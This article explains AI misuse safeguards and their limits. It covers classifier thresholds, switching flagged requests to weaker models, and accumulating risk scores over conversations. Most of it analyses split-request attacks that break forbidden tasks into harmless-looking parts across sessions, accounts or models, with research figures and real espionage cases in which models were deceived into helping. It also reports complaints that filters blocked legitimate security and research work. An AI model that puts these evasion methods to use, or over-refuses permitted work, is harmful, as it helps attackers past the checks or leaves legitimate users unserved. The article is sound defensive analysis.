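With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a more capable AI model with written instructions. If it found 80% of the truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment found 78% of those, then only 62% of the truly harmful conversations would have been caught by both. Self-assessment may also have caught some that the stronger classifier missed, but the test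 would count those as false positives. 凤凰网 reports the 78% as the share of potential violations caught, without mentioning that another classifier labeled them.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a million conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, far too many to refuse every flagged conversation, so Anthropic runs the check in the background. According to 凤凰网, it groups the flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff. The company found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer this way, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

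Grouping flags by customer helps because false alarms are spread over many customers. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 10 false flags, so 200 flags would stand out. A customer with 100,000 would get about 1,000 false flags, so reviewers need to look at the rate as well as the count.

The same article reports that, in a test, using self-assessment as a live filter reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. A live block shows attackers which message set it off, so they can reword that message until it passes. A background check gives them no such feedback, but the model has already answered by the time anyone reads the flag.

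### Matching the threshold to the action

How low a threshold can sensibly go depends on what happens to the people above it. Let F be the cost of acting on a harmless request and S the harm that acting on a harmful request prevents. If a request has probability p of being harmful, acting on it prevents p × S of harm on average and costs (1 − p) × F. Acting is worthwhile if p is above

t = F / (F + S)

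If the harm prevented (S) is 999 times the harm of a wrong refusal (F), the threshold t is 0.1%. If the service instead does something that bothers a harmless user only a tenth as much, such as switching to a weaker model, t falls to about 0.01%. The weaker model might still give an attacker half the help, which would halve S and raise t to about 0.02%. Nobody can measure F and S precisely, and the formula needs a well-calibrated probability, but it shows why a service might block very few requests while sending many more to a weaker model or a reviewer.

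### Answering in less detail

A refusal is simple, and an attacker learns from it only that the request failed. But refusals work badly for *dual-use* requests, which can have harmless or harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question could come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives.

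Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this is brittle when the intent is unclear, because the model can often answer safely at a high level even if the details would help someone do harm. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training models on the safety of the answer instead, so the model can explain the general principle and leave out the instructions. OpenAI says this made its models both safer and more helpful than refusal training, especially on dual-use subjects.

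Safe-completion is trained into the model rather than triggered by an external score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust. But an operator can apply the same idea with a filter. When a question about a salary record scores above a low threshold, the chatbot could give a region instead of an office, or a five-year range instead of the year of joining. The payroll clerk gets a less useful answer, and the user trying to identify record 212 has more candidates left after each question. The filter doesn't have to recognise the attack for this to work, though enough vague answers could still identify someone.

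### Switching to an older model

Anthropic's Fable models, its most capable public ones, pass many flagged requests to a weaker model. Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files, search results and stored memory. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8. Those about dual-use biology and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

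In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice about the switch, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. This gives some protection against split requests, because once one part is flagged, the user gets weaker help with the later parts. But the user can switch back, and the safeguards will stop the conversation again only if something in it still triggers them. Opus also has its own filters, so a request can fail twice.

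Developers who use the programming interface have to enable switching. If they don't, they receive a refusal when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic adds a category to the refusal that shows which classifier blocked the request, so developers can distinguish a block from the model's own decision to decline. Evaluators can also use the category to tell which layer stopped an attack.

Anthropic was able to start with a very low threshold because it could switch models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. The company calls this harmless but blocked content a safety margin. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

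In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained it. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have reduced them, but it would have missed more of the dangerous requests. If a question about a lab result and a question about making a virus more dangerous get the same score, no threshold can separate them, but retraining can. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no recall figure. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

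### Complaints about false alarms

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a hidden safeguard that limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that researchers and developers objected within hours. The company backed down the next day, telling Fortune that affected requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

The secrecy had a technical reason. In a statement that the news site LeoDex quotes in *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly" and produce very few false positives, but that choosing them had been a mistake. Attackers who can see a filter react can search for its limits, so the operator needs a wider margin, which catches more harmless users. The weak results of self-assessment as a live filter fit this explanation. But a hidden switch gives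 harmless users worse answers and no reason to suspect the filter, and it could lead a researcher comparing models to publish wrong results.

Users also complain about visible blocks. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for people in this position, but the engineer objects that applicants must wait several business days, hand over identity documents and give up any exemption from data retention, without a guarantee of approval. The engineer fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and argues that criminals can do the same.

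That last argument is strongest for ordinary flaws like this one, where a freely available model is good enough. It is weaker for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out, which are the ones Anthropic says it wants to block. But the filter evidently catches plenty of ordinary work too, since Anthropic warns users on its help page to expect high rates of switching on cybersecurity tasks.

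Anthropic's replies have been much the same since June. It says it is tuning the classifiers, asks users to report mistakes and offers an appeal form for requests sent through the programming interface. It also cites an average rate of switches, which was below 5% of sessions in its early data, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. Some developers answered that the number means little without knowing whose sessions they were. They have a point, because if security engineers accounted for 2% of sessions and 80% of theirs were interrupted, they would add only 1.6 percentage points to the average.

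Anthropic's billing rules also hint at where the false alarms are. The company charges for requests that its biology, language-model development and reasoning-extraction classifiers block before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose those categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge engineers for requests blocked at that stage in the cybersecurity category.

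### Review and measures against accounts

Human reviewers can examine context that a classifier lacks, but they need access to the conversations. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will not keep any of theirs. In November, the company began a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse spread across many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud.

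A provider can also consider an account's record when deciding how to treat a new request. Anthropic says it uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false alarms on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A filter might allow a question from a long-standing business customer but block the same question from an account opened that morning. This could spare many established users with legitimate work, but new users with legitimate work would bear more of the false alarms, and a stolen account with a good record would be more useful to an attacker. Suspending an account is much harsher than refusing one message, so it should require a higher threshold or several independent flags, preferably with a person making the decision.

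### Measuring both kinds of error

A filter that refuses everything scores perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that also tests models on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. One of the index's five evaluations tests whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreak techniques. The overall score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals.

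The weighting can hide large differences between models. If correct refusals counted double, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.3. One that refused 99% and answered 80% would score almost the same, 92.7, but would refuse twice as many harmless requests. An operator choosing between them should look at the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, but runs downloadable models without safety classifiers. A determined attacker would encounter the models under these conditions, but the index therefore compares some models with their filters and others without. For now, it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out matters that depend heavily on context, such as data privacy, so a model could score very well and still serve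 the payroll clerk badly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for harmful requests alone, covering models released in November. In its tests of requests for help with chemical weapons, one jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts succeeded independently, which is a simplification, 20 of them would give an attacker about a 25% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

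## How splitting a request gets past a filter

A split request gets past a stateless filter if every part scores below the threshold. Suppose a task has seven parts and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. If the highest-scoring part gets 0.4, all seven pass. A binary filter also passes all seven if its classifier labels each one safe. If the filter uses a graded score, the operator could lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the highest-scoring part, but this helps only if few ordinary requests score that high.

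*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, presents this condition as the "Decomposition Detectability Threshold" theorem. The paper defines a plan's fragmentation score as 1 minus the highest score that any classifier gives any part. The theorem is that a plan gets past every classifier with threshold t if and only if its fragmentation score is above 1 − t, which follows directly from the definition. A better classifier might therefore still help by giving one of the parts a higher score, although the paper claims that the theorem rules this out. The paper's small study of invented workplace requests suggests that an AI system can split a task into harmless-looking steps without the user's help.

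*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger argument against relying on a better classifier. Ordinary users also ask for many of the parts that an attacker needs. If an attacker and a student send the same words, a filter that reads only the current request has no basis for treating them differently. It must refuse both or help both, however much training data it has.

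### How often the parts pass

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that operate databases, file stores and messaging systems. A language model split each task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three moderation classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, then judged each part separately, and each classifier labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

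The researchers also gave the tasks to seven agents, first whole and then in parts, and cleared the conversation between parts. Six of the agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks, and the attack success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, which ran a smaller open model, refused fewer than a quarter of even the whole tasks. Most split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

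These figures probably overstate how well an arbitrary harmful task would split, because the researchers designed the tasks to divide cleanly. Sun and colleagues started with 491 forbidden programming tasks and, by using separate requests, got working results for 262 of them. In the other cases, the code didn't work or its parts didn't fit together properly.

Splitting a task more finely also gives a filter more chances to flag a part. If a classifier flags 3% of parts at random, a six-part task has about a 17% chance of at least one flag, and a thirteen-part task about a 33% chance. But a stateless filter blocks only the flagged part, so the attacker keeps the other answers.

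### Harm and evidence of intent

A part's harmfulness is the damage its answer could do by itself. Its evidence of intent is how much it raises the probability that the user is planning something harmful. A classifier can correctly label a part harmless even when that part is useful evidence of the user's intent.

Harm scores close to zero add up slowly. If each request scores 0.001, an operator summing them would need 500 requests to reach a threshold of 0.5, and by then the total would mostly identify heavy users of the service.

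Evidence can grow much faster. As an invented example, suppose one user in a million is an attacker who needs the answers to three harmless requests, A, B and C. Suppose also that 1% of ordinary users ask for A, 1% for B and 1% for C, and that asking for one makes an ordinary user no likelier to ask for another. The chance that a user is the attacker follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of attackers who make the request / share of ordinary users who make it)

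The attacker is certain to ask for A, so a request for A multiplies the odds by 1/0.01, or 100. They rise from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. Each further request multiplies them by another 100, so after all three the odds are even. The same result comes from counting the people in a service with a million users:

| What one account has asked for | Ordinary users who match | Chance that the user is the attacker |
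|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A and B | 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| A, B and C | 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| A, B and C, if half the ordinary users who ask for A also ask for B and C | 5,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |

No request in the table is more harmful than any other. The evidence comes entirely from their combination, and a stateless filter only ever has the information in the first row.

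If the attacker uses three accounts and asks for one part from each, every account stays at about 1 in 10,000. Recording each account's full history would not help a monitor, because no account has done anything unusual.

The last row of the table shows an equally serious problem, which arises without any effort from the attacker. If A, B and C are steps in a common and legitimate project, thousands of ordinary users will ask for all three. Requests for B and C then only double the odds, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The questions about salary record 212 are probably like this, since payroll clerks ask them too, so asking all three is weak evidence of an attempt to identify anyone.

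The threshold worked out earlier is 0.1% for a harm 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If requests for A, B and C are independent, the probability of harm from a user who has made all three is far above that threshold. If the requests usually go together, the probability is 0.02%, and the user should get an answer.

The example also assumes that the service knows to look for A, B and C together, but no service has a complete list of harmful combinations. If it watched for 1,000 combinations as rare as this one, about 1,000 ordinary users in a million would match one of them by chance. With only one attacker among them, a user who matched would have about a 0.1% chance of being the attacker.

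The parts of a split request may not resemble each other. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. A search for similar wording would not connect these questions. *Magnet* (2026) describes the problem as a user collecting capabilities, one harmless task at a time, until together they form a worrying pattern.

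Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who uses accounts the service can't link and tries each part once. They prove that a monitor can do well against this attacker only if ordinary requests for the same parts come from recognisable groups, such as established accounts.

### How much the answers give away

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described splitting for language models and called the method "mosaic prompts". The user has to know how the pieces fit together, although the model may be able to explain that too. The researchers concluded that no filter could guarantee safety without severely restricting the model's uses. They recommended treating misuse as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

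A later paper by some of the same researchers measures what the attacker learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, point out that tests of jailbreaks usually check whether the model wrote something forbidden. A split request can succeed without any forbidden answer, so such a test would count it as a failure. They look instead at the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after talking to the model:

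leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02. Without the first factor in the formula, the measure would give the same score to an attacker who is now 90% sure of the answer and one who still has almost no idea.

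To test this, the researchers took 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that at least one of two safety classifiers had flagged. A small attacker model sent a series of harmless-looking questions to a much larger model, which had filters on its input and output, and then answered the original question. On average, this attack leaked more information than PAIR, an established automated jailbreak method, and triggered the filters less often. It also worked on a model whose developers had tried to remove the dangerous knowledge.

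The experiment used models from 2024 and questions that experts had not considered explicitly dangerous. Picking the right answer from a short list is also much easier than carrying out an attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filters let useful information through, but weaker evidence about how much real harm would follow.

The information leaked by separate answers can add up even when their harm scores don't. Suppose a filter guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers from separate conversations leak at most k × ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. That term disappears if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. In that case, with ε at 0.1, twenty answers could leak up to 2, about as much as moving from 10% to 90% confidence. Many sets of twenty answers would leak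 far less. But if the filter has no record of earlier conversations, its designer has to set a very strict limit on each answer to guarantee a low total.

A risk score is a poor substitute for this measure. An answer that a classifier scores at 0.001 might give one attacker the last missing piece of information and be useless to another. Calculating the leakage would require knowing which forbidden question the attacker wants answered and what the attacker already believes.

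Strict limits also affect ordinary users, and Glukhov and colleagues put a bound on how much. The information that an ordinary user can gain from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the limit ε;
- whatever would still be unknown about the ordinary user's question to someone who had the forbidden answer;
- any information in the answer that points the attacker towards a harmless conclusion.

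In the salary example, the forbidden question is whose salary is in record 212. Anyone who knows the answer can also find out which office that person works in, so the second quantity is close to zero when a payroll clerk asks about the office. Unless the third quantity is large, the clerk can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to learn. If the ordinary user's question is unrelated to the forbidden one, the second quantity is large and the limit need not reduce what that user can learn.

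This trade-off applies to a filter that treats all users alike. A chatbot that checks the clerk's job and permissions before answering could tell the clerk the office and refuse everyone else. The access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 can therefore avoid the bound, at least for services that identify their users, which public chatbots usually don't.

### Combining a strong model with an unrestricted one

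If any reasonable filter would block part of a harmful task, an attacker can take that part to a different model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that many malicious tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A strong model with good safeguards can do the difficult work, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse can do the rest.

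They tested this on 300 requests for computer code with a deliberate security flaw, and another AI model judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, which anyone could download, succeeded 2% of the time alone. Splitting the task but having Llama do both kinds of work raised this only to 3.3%, while splitting it between the two models raised it to 43%.

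The gain depended heavily on the weaker model. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose from 25% to 31%. An attacker whose unrestricted model can already do the job gains less from a strong one, and downloadable models have improved greatly since 2024. But in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, a small open model with its refusals removed accepted every whole task and completed none.

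Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a harmful output. No change to the strong model's output filter would help, since the model's outputs are harmless. A monitor also has less evidence, because the most revealing part of the request never reaches the service. If the attacker in the earlier example gets C from an unrestricted model, the service receives only A and B, and the chance that the user is the attacker falls from about 50% to 1%.

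### Stronger models and partial answers

Harmless answers can become more useful to an attacker as models improve. Liao and colleagues took 600 harmful goals and had one model turn each into five neutral questions. Different models answered the questions, and the first model combined the answers. A panel of four AI judges then compared the combined answers in pairs. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, the combined answers tended to be more useful for the harmful goal when they came from larger models. The judges only compared texts, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the results would have worked.

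The paper also makes a theoretical argument, comparing a real model with an ideal one that perfectly reproduces the kind of answers found in its training data. The two models' chances of producing a forbidden result differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where k is the number of parts and Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. As models improve, Δ shrinks, and their risk approaches that of the ideal model. However, with five parts the bound reaches 1, the largest difference possible, when Δ is only 0.4. Since Δ covers a whole answer, an average gap of 0.002 per token is enough to reach 0.4 in a 200-token answer. The bound is probably too loose to be very useful for answers of normal length, so the paper's case depends on its experiments.

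The results don't all agree. Kothamasu and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than agents using the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they attribute to overthinking. However, they ran the larger models only once, and their agents operated software, which is a different task from answering questions.

Refusals can also weaken the combined answer. In Liao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's model flatly refused 11% of the neutral questions. If those refusals were spread at random, about 44% of its five-question sets would have had at least one gap. Its combined results were comparatively weak. GPT-5.2 flatly refused only 1.8% of the questions but partially refused 19%, more than any other model. Its results were still competitive, and the researchers argue that partial refusals can contain usable fragments.

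This complicates matters for services that answer risky questions in less detail instead of refusing. The comparison between the two models suggests that anyone who tests partial answers should also test what an attacker can do with several of them. It doesn't show that flat refusals would have made GPT-5.2 safer, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Split requests in real attacks

The best-documented case is the spying operation against thirty organisations mentioned earlier, which Anthropic found in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a system that divided attacks into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The company estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work,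 while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers deceived Claude both by splitting up their requests and by saying that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, but gives no figures that separate its effect from that of splitting.

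The company says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This should be expected, since evidence of intent can accumulate even while each task looks acceptable. Some of that evidence came from the rate of the requests rather than their content. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Many businesses now run automated agents at similar speeds, so a high rate would be weaker evidence today. Some of the intrusions had already succeeded by the time the company detected the attack, and mapping the whole operation took another ten days.

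Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a broader set of cases in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. The researchers read logs of prompts that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had left on attackers' computers, and found that spreading risky work over several sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. In one operation, the attackers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and reported that the operation broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

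*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions only splitting in its headline, but many of the attackers used the simpler method of claiming to own the equipment they targeted. Talos lists such claims among the most common methods, and the models often accepted them without proof. If attackers make this claim as readily as honest engineers do, it should hardly change a model's estimate of intent.

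How common splitting is can't be determined from the logs, because Talos obtained them through the attackers' mistakes and doesn't count how often each method appeared or failed. In one case, the model began to refuse only after it had supplied the basic attack software. In another, the attacker gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one.

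## Adding up risk scores over a conversation

A monitor that remembers earlier messages needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision. The simplest rule flags a conversation as soon as any message reaches the threshold. This rule misses a split request whose parts all score below the threshold, and it raises more false alarms as conversations get longer. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector with this rule flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it scored each user message alone. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, it flagged 22% of them and missed slightly fewer attacks.

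The usual alternative to judging each message separately is to keep a running total of risk scores over the conversation. Whether this catches a split request depends partly on the formula, but more on whether the parts score higher than ordinary messages.

### Four formulas on the same scores

The table applies four formulas to five invented conversations, with a threshold of 0.7. Each cell gives the message at which the total first reaches the threshold.

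| Scores in the conversation | Weighted average | Plain sum | Sum with a decay factor of 0.5 | CUSUM with an allowance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every message | never | 35th | never | never |
| 0.1 for every message | never | 7th | never | never |
| 0.3 for every message | never | 3rd | never | 4th |
| 0 for four messages, then 0.9 | never | 5th | 5th | 5th |
| 0.05 for each of the three salary questions | never | never | never | never |

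A *weighted average* usually gives recent messages more weight. In the version that Corll examines, the weights rise from 1 for the first message to 2 for the latest. Like any average, it can never exceed the highest single score. So if no single message reaches the threshold, the average won't either, however long the user persists. Corll tried it on nine handwritten attacks, and five scored only 0.3 to 0.5, even though every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

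The average can also miss attacks that a stateless filter would catch. In the fourth row, a message scoring 0.9 follows four harmless ones, which keep the average down to 0.24.

A *plain sum* catches persistence, but it also grows with the length of the conversation. It blocks a user at message 35 even if each message scores a negligible 0.02. This sensitivity to length can make a sum look much better in a test than it is. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that in the sessions they took from CoSafe, a public dataset, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one. Counting messages separates the two groups perfectly, so a sum could do very well on that data without detecting anything about the content.

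A *decayed sum* shrinks the old total before adding each new score:

new total = d × old total + new score

If every message scores s, the total levels off at s/(1 − d). With d at 0.5, a conversation scoring 0.3 per message approaches a total of 0.6 and never triggers the filter. With d at 0.6, the same conversation would trigger it at the sixth message. Whatever the decay factor, a conversation can continue indefinitely without triggering the filter if every message scores below 0.7 × (1 − d). The benefit of decay is that an isolated odd remark soon has little effect on the total. With d at 0.5, a message that scored 0.6 contributes less than 0.08 after three more messages.

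*CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from industrial quality control that the statistician Ewing Page published in 1954. It subtracts an allowance from every score and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + new score − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.1, a conversation scoring 0.3 per message gains 0.2 each time and crosses 0.7 at the fourth message. One that scores 0.1 per message stays at zero, so length alone no longer triggers the filter. The floor at zero stops users from offsetting risky messages with earlier harmless ones. Without it, fifty messages scoring 0 would take the total to −5, and a user could then send 28 messages scoring 0.3 without triggering the filter.

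CUSUM also shows reviewers where to start reading. According to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), the standard estimate of when the change began is the last time the total was reset. But CUSUM detects only that scores have stayed above the allowance. A novelist's innocent conversation about a crime story might also average 0.3 per message, and the filter would stop it at the fourth message too.

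### CUSUM in practice

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs CUSUM over the messages of a conversation. Before each answer, a small network reads the protected model's internal activations and estimates the risk, p, that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. The system converts p to *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations as the allowance.

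Adding log-odds instead of raw scores makes small scores count for much more. Suppose ordinary messages score 0.01 and the parts of a split request score 0.03. A plain sum would need 24 parts to reach 0.7. With log-odds, each part adds about 1.1 to the total, which multiplies the odds by slightly more than three, so six parts multiply them by more than 800. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example with requests A, B and C, and so is the weakness, which is that it treats each part as independent evidence. If ordinary users' messages also score 0.03, the parts add nothing to the total.

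On its main test set, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks and raised its alarm an average of 1.1 turns before the model gave in. It wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks and caught them earlier, but it wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. CUSUM reduced false alarms here by requiring more evidence before SafeDream acted. SafeDream also simulates how a doubtful conversation might continue, and without that component it caught only 75.4% of attacks.

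A false-positive rate of 7.9% is far too high for refusing requests on a busy service. The rate might well be higher on real traffic, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless test conversations and the researchers replaced any in which one of three classifiers had flagged a message.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

total = peak + 0.45 × share of messages that match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

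The formula caps the total at 1, and the filter blocks at 0.7 or above. The peak is the highest score of any message, so an alarming message counts in full. The share is the proportion of scored messages that match at least one suspicious pattern, so persistence raises the total. The third term adds 0.15 for each extra category of pattern, because someone who combines a claim of authority with an attempt to change the model's role is probably trying several approaches. The two bonuses are 0.2 if scores have risen steadily over at least the last three messages, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message.

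Corll works through three conversations of four messages each:

| Message scores | Peak | Persistence | Categories | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | allowed |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 | 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | blocked |

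A weighted average would give the last conversation 0.5 and let it through. Because the formula uses a share of messages rather than a count, a long harmless conversation's score doesn't rise towards the threshold as it does with a plain sum.

Using a share causes trouble in short conversations, though. By the formula, a single message scoring 0.5 gets a total of 0.95, the same as four in a row. By default, according to Corll's paper, the filter starts scoring only when the conversation has at least two user messages. This exempts one-message conversations, but two-message conversations still have the problem. If a user says hello and then sends a message scoring 0.5, the total is 0.725 and the filter blocks the message. With two harmless messages first, the total would have been 0.65.

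The total can also fall during a conversation. In the second example, it drops from 0.525 after two messages to 0.45 after the harmless third one. Corll blames this dilution for 15 of the attacks the filter missed in testing.

The formula would also be difficult to use with an AI classifier because it counts any score above zero as a match. This makes sense for Corll's patterns, which give most messages exactly zero, but an AI classifier almost never gives a score of exactly zero. In practice, every message would count as a match, the persistence term would always be 0.45, and any message scoring 0.25 or more would trigger a block. The operator would need to choose a minimum score for a match and test it.

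### How well Corll's formula did

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Most flags were correct only because about one conversation in 18 was an attack, a far higher share than on most real services.

The attack conversations were synthetic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. Those sentences came from the same categories of suspicious phrase that the filter looks for. The recall figure is therefore good evidence that the formula adds up matches sensibly, but little evidence of how often real attackers use such phrases. The harmless conversations were more realistic, since 10,000 of them were real conversations with ChatGPT. However,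 these 10,000 all had at least three user messages, so the false-positive rate may not reflect the problem with two-message conversations.

Corll also varied the persistence factor, which is 0.45 by default. Between 0.375 and 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false positives rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition, but it happened because dozens of test conversations had the same structure. Every message in them matched one of the two pattern categories with a weight of 0.3 and nothing else, so each conversation's total was 0.3 plus the persistence factor. That total is 0.675 with a factor of 0.375, and exactly 0.7, the threshold, with a factor of 0.4. Real attacks would probably vary more, so recall would rise more gradually. Corll then picked 0.45 because it gave the best F1 on these same conversations, which may make the result look slightly better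 than it is.

A free firewall for AI applications uses the formula. Its website, Parapet's *Open-source LLM security*, advertises the 90.8% and 1.20% figures and the ability to detect attacks "distributed across conversation turns". It doesn't mention that the attacks used in testing were synthetic, or that the formula failed completely on another kind of attack.

### Attacks in innocuous words

Corll tried the formula on two further datasets, SafeMTData and an Anthropic dataset of social-engineering attacks. Neither the formula nor the weighted average caught any of the attacks in either dataset. Corll says this is expected because the attacks use deliberately innocuous language. He treats them as a different problem and leaves both datasets out of the main results.

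The 0% figure is the relevant one for split requests, because SafeMTData contains attacks that divide a forbidden goal into harmless-looking questions. If no message matches a pattern, the peak and the share of matching messages are both zero, and there are no categories to count. Changing the threshold or persistence factor can't fix that, and neither can using a plain sum or CUSUM. Corll's filter would also give the questions about salary record 212 a score of zero, since asking for an office or a year of joining matches none of its patterns.

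This is partly because the patterns match wording rather than purpose. A classifier that scored each part for evidence of intent rather than for harm might produce scores worth adding. Otherwise, the designer needs something else to add up.

### Adding up what the answers reveal

Adding up risk scores works for some secrets. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers an attacker who gets an AI agent to leak a password one character at a time. Its monitor, NIMBUS, estimates how much each answer reveals about the secret, adds up the estimates and compares the total with a budget. A plain sum is the right formula here because the risk comes from how much has leaked, not from how suspicious the user sounds.

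The salary chatbot could do the same with the number of records that still match. An answer that halves the number of matching records reveals one *bit* of information. Learning the office cuts the 400 records to 60, which is 2.7 bits. The year of joining cuts them to 8, another 2.9 bits. If only one of those eight people works part-time, the last answer reveals 3 more bits. The total is 8.6 bits, the amount needed to pick one record out of 400. With a budget of 5 bits, the chatbot would answer the first question and refuse the second, because the total would reach 5.6.

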